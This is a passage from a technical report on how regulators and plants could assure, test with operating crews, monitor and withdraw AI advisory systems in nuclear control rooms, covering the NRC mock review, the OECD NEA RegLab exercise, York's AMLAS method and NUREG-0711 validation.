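Seven of the twelve themes concern use in the plant. The team's main lesson also concerned deployment: developers should analyze it during research and development, and reviewers should pay close attention to it. The team also recommended considering the readiness check for real applications and publishing the evaluation criteria in advance. It left for future work the idea of basing the required accuracy on the AI's effect on system safety. Without such a requirement, an applicant could address all twelve themes and still not know whether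 94% accuracy is enough.

None of the themes covers how often a crew accepts a wrong diagnosis. The safety evaluation does cover excessive trust, so the reviewers may have raised the issue elsewhere. But for a system that advises operators in real time, reviewers need to ask about this separately and expect simulator results in response.

The team expected to publish its report in early 2026, and Dennis said it would be a research information letter, one of the NRC's options for AI guidance. The agenda in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* shows that the team presented a draft on 12 March. The final report does not appear to be public yet, so for now the exercise is better evidence of what reviewers would ask than of which answers they would accept.

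### The Nuclear Energy Agency's exercise

A larger group tried a similar exercise without a specific product. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), runs the International Regulatory Laboratory (RegLab), in which regulators and companies discuss a new technology before anyone applies to use it. The project runs from March 2025 to September 2027 (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025, *International Regulatory Sandbox*).

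About 30 people from seven countries met in Toronto in October 2025, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. They included regulators, plant operators, vendors and other technologists. Their hypothetical AI monitored real-time data from many sensors and looked for behavior that departed from normal operation. It had four purposes:

- to detect plant faults early
- to understand and manage risk as plant conditions change
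- to schedule maintenance according to risk
- to justify running the plant closer to its operating limits

These purposes need very different safety cases. An AI that gives an early warning adds protection as long as the old alarms and checks remain. Using an AI to justify running closer to a limit reduces the plant's safety margin, so a mistake could leave the crew less time to recover than before.

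Participants in the International RegLab Project developed a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection. They saw potential for better safety margins, earlier detection and lower costs. The two main obstacles they identified were explaining the AI's output and assuring the quality of its data. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* summarizes the results, and the full report is on the website of Ennuvo, a project partner.

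They concluded that an AI should be able to "show its working" in a form that reviewers can measure and audit, but that explainability alone is not enough where a failure could seriously affect safety. This seems right, because a clear and faithful explanation can still rely on readings from a faulty flow meter. An independent protection should work even when nobody has the time or means to test the explanation.

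Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) gives more detail on the protections the group discussed. Fixed rules or a physics model could check the AI's output, or the AI could serve only as a second opinion on a conventional analysis. Tight boundaries could stop the AI from giving advice in conditions outside its training. The group also wanted independent checks of the data and a record of where it came from.

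The group also worried that staff might lose skills or fear for their jobs, and that legal responsibility for acting on live plant data might become less clear if regulators could see it. It recommended work on testing standards, training, the limits of acceptable use and the risks that remain after other protections are in place.

The exercise produced expert agreement about a hypothetical system, with no test results. This agreement is weaker evidence than a trial, but still informative because some participants would have to approve such systems and others would like to sell them.

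### York's method for building the case

The University of York's method, AMLAS, is more detailed than either exercise about what developers should do before a review. It has six stages:

1. **Scope.** Engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the machine-learning component has to meet.
2. **Requirements.** They turn these into things that someone can measure. For a car that detects pedestrians, one requirement is that the box drawn around a person is no more than 10% too large in any dimension.
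3. **Data.** They specify the data, collect them and check them.
4. **Learning.** They train the model, test it and record the reasons for their choices.
5. **Verification.** They check the model against the safety requirements.
6. **Deployment.** They install the model in the larger system and test the two together.

Each stage ends with a written piece of the argument, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage after a bad result. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a complete worked case for a car's emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the process. One example in the University of York's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* is a system that advises doctors on treating sepsis, which is closer to a control-room advisor than a braking system is.

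AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. Hawkins and colleagues expect a separate analysis of the whole system to set the tolerable level of risk. They tell engineers to consider human oversight and automation bias when setting the component's requirements, but doing so doesn't show that a crew will catch mistakes. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes York's separate guidance for whole systems as sitting above AMLAS.

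| Claim | NRC and laboratories' mock review | RegLab | AMLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Detailed questions, but no pass mark yet | General call for testing standards | Strongest: covers requirements, data, training and testing |
| Uncertainty | Asks how to check calibration | Recommends standards | The developer has to add a requirement |
| Basis | Asks for the logic behind a diagnosis | Wants output that people can audit | Explains why to trust the model, not why it gave one answer |
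| Safe use | Considers misreading and excessive trust | Covers skills and training | Leaves most of it to the whole-system safety case |

The gap under uncertainty follows from how AMLAS defines safety requirements. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes them as always based on performance and robustness. A developer could still make calibration one of the performance requirements.

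The three approaches fit together fairly well. A developer could use AMLAS to produce the evidence on accuracy, the mock review's questions to find what is missing, and RegLab's protections for cases where the AI is wrong. ONR used AMLAS as a reference in its exercise, and Hawkins spoke about assuring machine learning at the symposium where the NRC team presented its draft.

### What a language model would add

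None of the three yet covers a language model that answers operators' questions during an upset. Dave and colleagues had already connected GPT-4 to PRO-AID, but the mock application, as presented, contains only the diagnostic program. To add the language model, the applicant would have to identify the exact model version, prompt and document library, and report how often answers change when an operator rewords a question, how often they contain unsupported statements, and how often they omit a caution. Reviewers would need to score each task separately, such as finding a procedure or diagnosing a leak.

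RegLab would need a new mock case in which an operator questions the AI while plant conditions are changing. RegLab's recommendation of tight boundaries is also harder to apply to language, because software can reject a pressure reading outside the training range, but there is no equally simple range for questions. The project's next exercise came slightly closer to this kind of use. OECD NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) reports that about 40 people met in Korea in May to consider AI agents for maintenance planning, with and without human supervision. The report on that exercise has not yet been published.

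A more basic difficulty is that AMLAS is mainly for models that developers train in advance on examples labeled with the right answer. When a plant buys a general language model, the vendor holds most of the evidence for the data and learning stages. ONR notes that vendors' intellectual property can limit the evidence they supply, while the plant's operator remains legally accountable. The safety case would then have to rest more on tests of the finished system and on protections outside the model.

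The requirements would also have to be more specific than "gives helpful answers". One measurable requirement is that the unit and valve numbers in an answer match those in the procedure in force, which ordinary software can check.

The case would be much easier to make if the developer had the language model only choose a procedure step and used ordinary software to display the official text with its cautions. Testers could then score each choice as right, wrong or an abstention, which is the kind of task AMLAS suits. The plant would still have to show that crews notice when the model chooses the wrong step, because the official text for that step would look just as authoritative.

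## How would the system be tested with operating crews and rechecked in service?

Integrated system validation is the established way to learn how a real crew behaves when the advice is wrong, which software tests alone may not reveal. Operating crews run realistic simulator scenarios to show that people and equipment together perform safely. The NRC sets out its expectations in the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), or NUREG-0711, and its display guidelines of January 2026 still refer reviewers to that document.

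NUREG-0711 calls for a test with operating crews when a change to a plant may alter operators' tasks, make them more demanding, or interfere with existing displays and procedures. This clearly includes an AI that diagnoses faults for the crew, but probably not a document search that only maintenance planners use.

### What NUREG-0711 expects

The scenarios should cover normal running, accidents, failed instruments and displays, and the human actions that matter most in the plant's PRA. Some should provoke errors so that testers can see whether the crew recovers. NUREG-0711 warns against relying on textbook accidents or on cases that everyone expects to go well. In one of its examples, which would suit an AI trial, a steam generator tube ruptures while the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it are not working. The remaining signs are slight changes in pressure and level that could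 have other causes.

The simulator should closely match the control room, including its noise and lighting, and present information with the same delay as in the plant. An AI's advice should therefore appear on the display used in the plant, after the same processing time. Participants should be licensed operators, not instructors or engineers. The applicant should exclude anyone who helped design the system or took part in earlier evaluations, and should not pick its best crews. Participants should train as plant staff would, until their performance levels off, but should not practice the test scenarios.

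Testers measure the state of the plant and the crew's task performance, situation awareness and workload, along with physical factors such as screen legibility. The applicant labels each measure in advance as pass/fail or diagnostic and explains where its criterion came from. The applicant must resolve any problem on a pass/fail measure before the NRC accepts the design. The NRC also rejects plans that leave the detailed method for later. This makes it harder for applicants to choose a standard after seeing the results.

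NuScale, for example, wanted six licensed operators to run up to 12 of its small modular reactors from one control room. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in August 2016 two crews each completed three demanding scenarios. According to the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* evaluation, NuScale used its PRA to determine how long crews had for the important human actions, about 30 minutes in the tightest cases, and required them to finish with a set margin to spare. A crew that finished in time but without that margin would have failed the scenario. For the later integrated system validation, NuScale (2020) used three crews and 12 scenarios.

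### When the system's behavior varies

NUREG-0711 mostly assumes that the operator's job stays the same throughout a scenario. In *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes (2020) examined whether the guidance works for adaptive automation, which takes on more or less of a task as conditions change, for example when the operator is overloaded. Of 13 guidelines on evaluation and validation, they found eight sufficient, three in need of improvement and two insufficient. One of the insufficient guidelines is to list the operator's main tasks in each scenario, but with adaptive automation those tasks change partway through.

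An advisory AI can cause the same difficulty without being adaptive in that sense. The operator has to check the diagnosis when the AI offers one, and make the diagnosis when it abstains. A test plan therefore needs a separate list of tasks and possible errors for each kind of output.

Higgins and colleagues also describe an adaptive system whose automation switches back and forth every few seconds because its trigger hovers around the threshold. Similarly, an advisory AI could make a diagnosis appear and vanish if its confidence hovers around its abstention threshold, and at least one test scenario should include this. Higgins and colleagues would also add measures of teamwork, trust and skill loss, which NUREG-0711 lacks.

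### A trial with four conditions

Suppose 12 crews take part, six from each of two similar plants. Each crew faces the four faults below, one without advice, one with correct advice, one with plausible but wrong advice, and one with advice that fails midway. The testers rotate the pairings so that three crews face each fault in each condition, and they vary the order of the faults. NUREG-0711 recommends this kind of balancing over random assignment, which controls bias well only when there are many crews.

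| Actual fault | Wrong advice | Evidence against the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Leak in a pump's thermal barrier | The outflow meter reads high | The cooling-water tank is filling |
| Relief valve stuck open | A pressure sensor reads low | The drain pipe is hot |
| Ruptured steam generator tube, radiation monitors failed | A feedwater flow meter reads low | The pressurizer level is falling |
| Feedwater valve drifting shut | A level sensor reads low | Two other level sensors agree with it |

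All four wrong answers attribute the problem to an instrument, which could lead the crew to leave the real fault alone. If the system is also allowed to recommend actions, one of its errors in the trial should be a harmful recommendation, such as cutting emergency injection. The best source of wrong advice for the trial is the system's own mistakes in earlier tests, shown with the confidence and explanation it gave at the time.

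In the fourth condition, the system gives a correct diagnosis and then freezes. For the thermal-barrier leak, the screen might keep showing "3 gallons a minute" while the leak grows to 20. If crews are likely to assume that no report means no fault, it would be worth adding a fifth condition in which the system runs normally but never reports the fault.

Crews who expect a trick will check everything. To reduce this effect, the testers can add eight scenarios with correct advice, so that only one of the 11 scenarios with AI contains a wrong diagnosis. Including one without AI, the 12 scenarios take nine hours at 45 minutes each, or about two days per crew with briefings. The NRC's *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara et al., 1997) recommends a double-blind procedure where possible. In this test, the people scoring the recordings could do so without seeing the AI's screen or knowing which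 condition they were watching.

| Measure | How the testers record it | Criterion set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Plant outcome | Simulator log | Pass/fail: the plant stays within its safety limits |
| Detection of the error | When someone first questions the advice or cites evidence against it | Pass/fail: before any step that is hard to undo |
| Time | From the first symptom to the correct action | Pass/fail: within 20 of the 30 minutes available |
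| Workload | Ratings after each scenario | Diagnostic: compared with the run without advice |
| Later unaided performance | New faults without AI, six months later | Diagnostic: compared with crews who never used the AI |

These criteria are illustrative. The last measure needs a comparison group because six months of ordinary training could improve a crew's diagnosis enough to hide a loss of skill caused by the AI.

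The run without advice is the baseline for the other three. Crews should perform better than the baseline with correct advice and will probably perform worse with wrong advice, and the trial gives a rough estimate of both differences. The run with the frozen screen tests whether a crew that loses the system does worse than one that never had it.

### What twelve crews can show

If all 12 crews pass when given wrong advice, the 95% upper bound on their probability of failure is still 22%. With three crews, it is 63%. Under the 3/n rule, testers would need about 300 crews without a failure to show that the human error probability is below 0.01. Running more scenarios with the same crews doesn't solve this, because a cautious crew will tend to be cautious every time and the scenarios test different tasks.

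Comparisons are also weak. Suppose four crews fail with wrong advice and none fails without advice. If the advice made no difference, all four failures would still fall in the same group one time in eight.

Researchers have long recognized that few crews are available for testing. *Novices as models of expert operators* describes how the NRC turned to students and simplified tasks because operators were hard to recruit. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021) collected specialists' papers on whether inferential statistics are meaningful at all in control-room validation. NUREG-0711 calls for both a statistical and a logical basis for the validation's conclusion, and with so few crews the conclusion has to rest mostly on the logical basis.

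A small trial is much better at exposing a serious weakness. If crews fail 30% of the time when the advice is wrong, 12 crews will produce at least one failure in about 99% of trials. Three crews would produce one in only 66% of trials, so seeing no failures among three crews is weak evidence against even a problem that large.

Completion times are also more informative than pass or fail results. Twelve crews that finish in 10 to 16 minutes give more reassurance than twelve that finish in 17 to 20, although both groups meet the limit. The recordings show how a crew went wrong. If two crews saw the tank filling but mistook it for normal makeup water, the developer knows what the display should highlight.

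Plants can also collect evidence after the trial. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) treats validation as continuing throughout a system's life, with data combined across stages. If 25 plants had six crews each, and every crew ran one wrong-advice scenario a year in routine training, the plants would collect 300 runs in two years. Those runs would provide less evidence than 300 independent ones because every crew would appear twice. They could be pooled only if the plants used the same version of the system.

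### Running the system with its output hidden

Before any crew relies on the system, the plant can run it on live data and store its advice without showing it to operators. This exposes the system to real noise, missing signals and maintenance work that a simulator may leave out.

NUREG-0711 covers a related case, in which a plant installs new displays beside the old ones before the new ones work. It warns that staff may use the new displays by mistake and says the plant should clearly mark them as non-functional. Keeping the AI's output out of the control room is safer than marking it.

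| Claim | Can a hidden trial test it? |
|---|---|
| False alarms are rare | Yes, for the plant conditions that occur during the trial |
| The software copes with late or missing data | Yes, if such problems occur |
| It would have warned earlier than the crew noticed | Yes, for the few faults that occur |
| It rarely misses a serious fault | Hardly, because serious faults are rare |
| It answers operators' questions well | Only by replaying questions from elsewhere, since nobody can ask it anything |
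| Crews reject wrong advice | No |
| Correct advice improves what crews do | No |

One reactor has 730 twelve-hour shifts a year. If a fault is present in one shift in 1,000, as in the earlier example, the chance of a year without one is 48%. Ten reactors would have about seven such faults a year. Even if the system caught all seven, its miss rate could still be as high as 35%.

The plant also needs a rule for handling real problems that the hidden system finds, because keeping quiet about a probable leak for the sake of the experiment would be indefensible. An engineer could review the output daily, report credible findings through the usual channels, and take urgent ones straight to the shift manager. The record should mark those cases, because the crew's later diagnosis is no longer independent of the AI's.

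### What to fix at approval

The results of these trials apply to one particular system. NUREG-0711 expects the applicant to compare the installed design with the one that it tested, and to correct or justify any difference. For an advisory AI, the approved record needs at least these items:

| Item | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, with a digital fingerprint of the file and of its supporting software |
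| Prompts and settings | Full text, randomness setting, and confidence and abstention thresholds |
| Documents | Every document number and revision, and how the software divides and searches them |
| Sensor inputs | Instrument, units, range, sampling rate, and treatment of missing readings |
| Display | Wording, layout, colors, rounding, and the notice shown when the system stops |
| Tested limits | Permitted users, tasks and plant conditions, with the test results behind them |

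If a vendor hosts the model on its own servers, the plant also needs a guarantee that the vendor will not change it without notice. Otherwise the plant can't show that the system in use is the one it tested.

### Three changes and what to retest

For example, suppose revision 8 of CC-12, an invented procedure for isolating a leaking thermal barrier, adds a second caution to step 4. The plant should confirm that the search returns revision 8 and never revision 7, and that both cautions appear on the screen. It should rerun every test question that depends on CC-12, plus a sample of others, because the added text can change search results for other questions. A model fine-tuned on revision 7 may also repeat the old step, so some questions should check for that. The revision does not affect the sensor-based diagnosis.

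A replaced sensor calls for different tests. Suppose the old gauge on the cooling-water tank showed 1% for every 20 gallons, and its wider-range replacement shows 1% for every 25. If nobody updates the software, a leak that adds 30 gallons will raise the reading by 1.2%, which the software will convert to 24 gallons. The flow meters will still show 30, so the system may flag one of them as faulty. The plant should check the units and scaling, repeat the simulated leaks with the new sensor's noise and delay, and remeasure false alarms and calibration. Running the system for a few weeks with its output hidden would show how the new readings behave in the plant.

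A vendor's model update is the largest change of the three, even if the screen looks the same. Suppose the old model answered 940 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one answers 960. The new model may have corrected 50 errors and introduced 30 new ones, some of them on questions where crews have learned to trust the system. The plant should examine those 30 individually and estimate the new model's error rate on fresh cases. CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that retraining can introduce new biases or fit a model too closely to its training data.

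| What to retest | Changed procedure | Replaced sensor | Vendor model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search, revisions and cautions | Yes | No | Yes, if the model answers from documents |
| Fault diagnosis and false alarms | No | Yes | Yes, if the model takes part in diagnosis |
| Calibration and abstention | For affected questions | Yes | Yes |
| Advice as displayed and stored | Spot check | Spot check | Yes |
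| Trial with crews | If the crew's task or timing changes | If the crew's own checks change | Repeat the wrong-advice and lost-advice runs |

The crew trial belongs in the last column because a new model may make different mistakes or explain them more persuasively. The rate at which crews failed when the old model gave wrong advice would then no longer apply. Before switching, the plant can run the new version alongside the old one with its output hidden from the crew. It should keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back.

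An existing American plant would also screen each change under 10 CFR 50.59. Screening changes one at a time can miss their combined effect. NUREG-0711 notes that a long series of small changes can leave a control room inconsistent and its staff poorly trained on the new parts. A full retest after a set number of small changes would be a sensible precaution.

### Checks in service

A system can get worse without any change to its software. CNSC, ONR and NRC distinguish data drift, in which the plant's data no longer resemble the training data, from model drift, in which the model no longer describes the process correctly. They recommend automated monitoring for both.

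NUREG-0711 calls for plants to track human performance, monitor the most important actions more closely, and catch any decline before it compromises safety. It does not call for repeating the full validation periodically. Simulator sessions are the natural place to track performance because real emergencies are too rare.

Accuracy in service can be measured only on resolved cases, where an inspection, laboratory sample or repair later established the cause. If the system gives 40 alerts, staff resolve 30, and 24 of those were right, accuracy is 80% on the resolved cases but could be anywhere from 60% to 85% overall, depending on the other ten. Missed faults produce no alert to investigate, so finding them requires a separate search through maintenance records and a sample of periods without alerts.

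Calibration drift takes a long time to detect because it takes many resolved cases. If 48 of 60 resolved cases at 90% confidence were right, the system is probably overconfident, since a well-calibrated system would get 48 or fewer right only about 1.5% of the time. If 16 of 20 were right, which is also 80%, the evidence is weak, because a well-calibrated system would do that badly 13% of the time. A system that gives eight alerts a year would need more than seven years to produce 60 cases, so plants using the same version should pool their results.

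The abstention rate is available much sooner. A jump from 2% to 6% after refueling suggests that the readings have moved away from the training data. A fall may mean that the system has become more confident without becoming more accurate.

The override rate, which is how often operators reject the advice, is harder to interpret. It may fall because the advice has improved or because operators have stopped checking. Agreement between operators and the AI is a poor measure of correctness for the same reason. Suppose two plants each receive 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 60 are wrong:

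| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted, out of 940 | 930 | 930 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 60 | 50 | 5 |
| Overall agreement | 98% | 93.5% |

Plant A has the higher agreement rate but also ten times as many accepted errors. Operators may also agree with the AI because they have just read its answer, or because both rely on the same faulty sensor. If the developer then retrains the model on the operators' decisions, the agreement score will rise whether or not the advice improves. It is more useful to compare the advice with a diagnosis the crew recorded before seeing it, though the diagnosis and the advice can both be wrong.

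### When to withdraw the system

The plant should decide before installation, while nobody yet depends on the system, the conditions for withdrawing it. Some events justify switching it off at once: an unapproved version is running, the system shows an old revision of a safety procedure, or it recommends an action that its rules forbid. The shift manager should be able to switch it off without asking the vendor.

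Other conditions need a threshold. If the safety case says that the system catches at least nine in ten leaks, one miss is weak evidence against that claim. But two misses among the first three real leaks would happen less than 3% of the time if the claim were true, which is enough to suspend the system while engineers investigate. Poor calibration in one plant condition might justify blocking advice only in that condition. If crews get worse at diagnosing problems unaided, the plant could increase practice without the AI and limit its use until their performance recovers.

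NUREG-0711 expects a plant to find the cause of a significant failure and take steps to prevent a repeat, so the system should not return to service just because a few weeks have passed without problems. Withdrawing the system is also risky if the plant has cut staff or dropped manual checks because it relied on the AI. The plant then has to restore those staff and checks before it switches the system off, or reduce power or shut down until it can.
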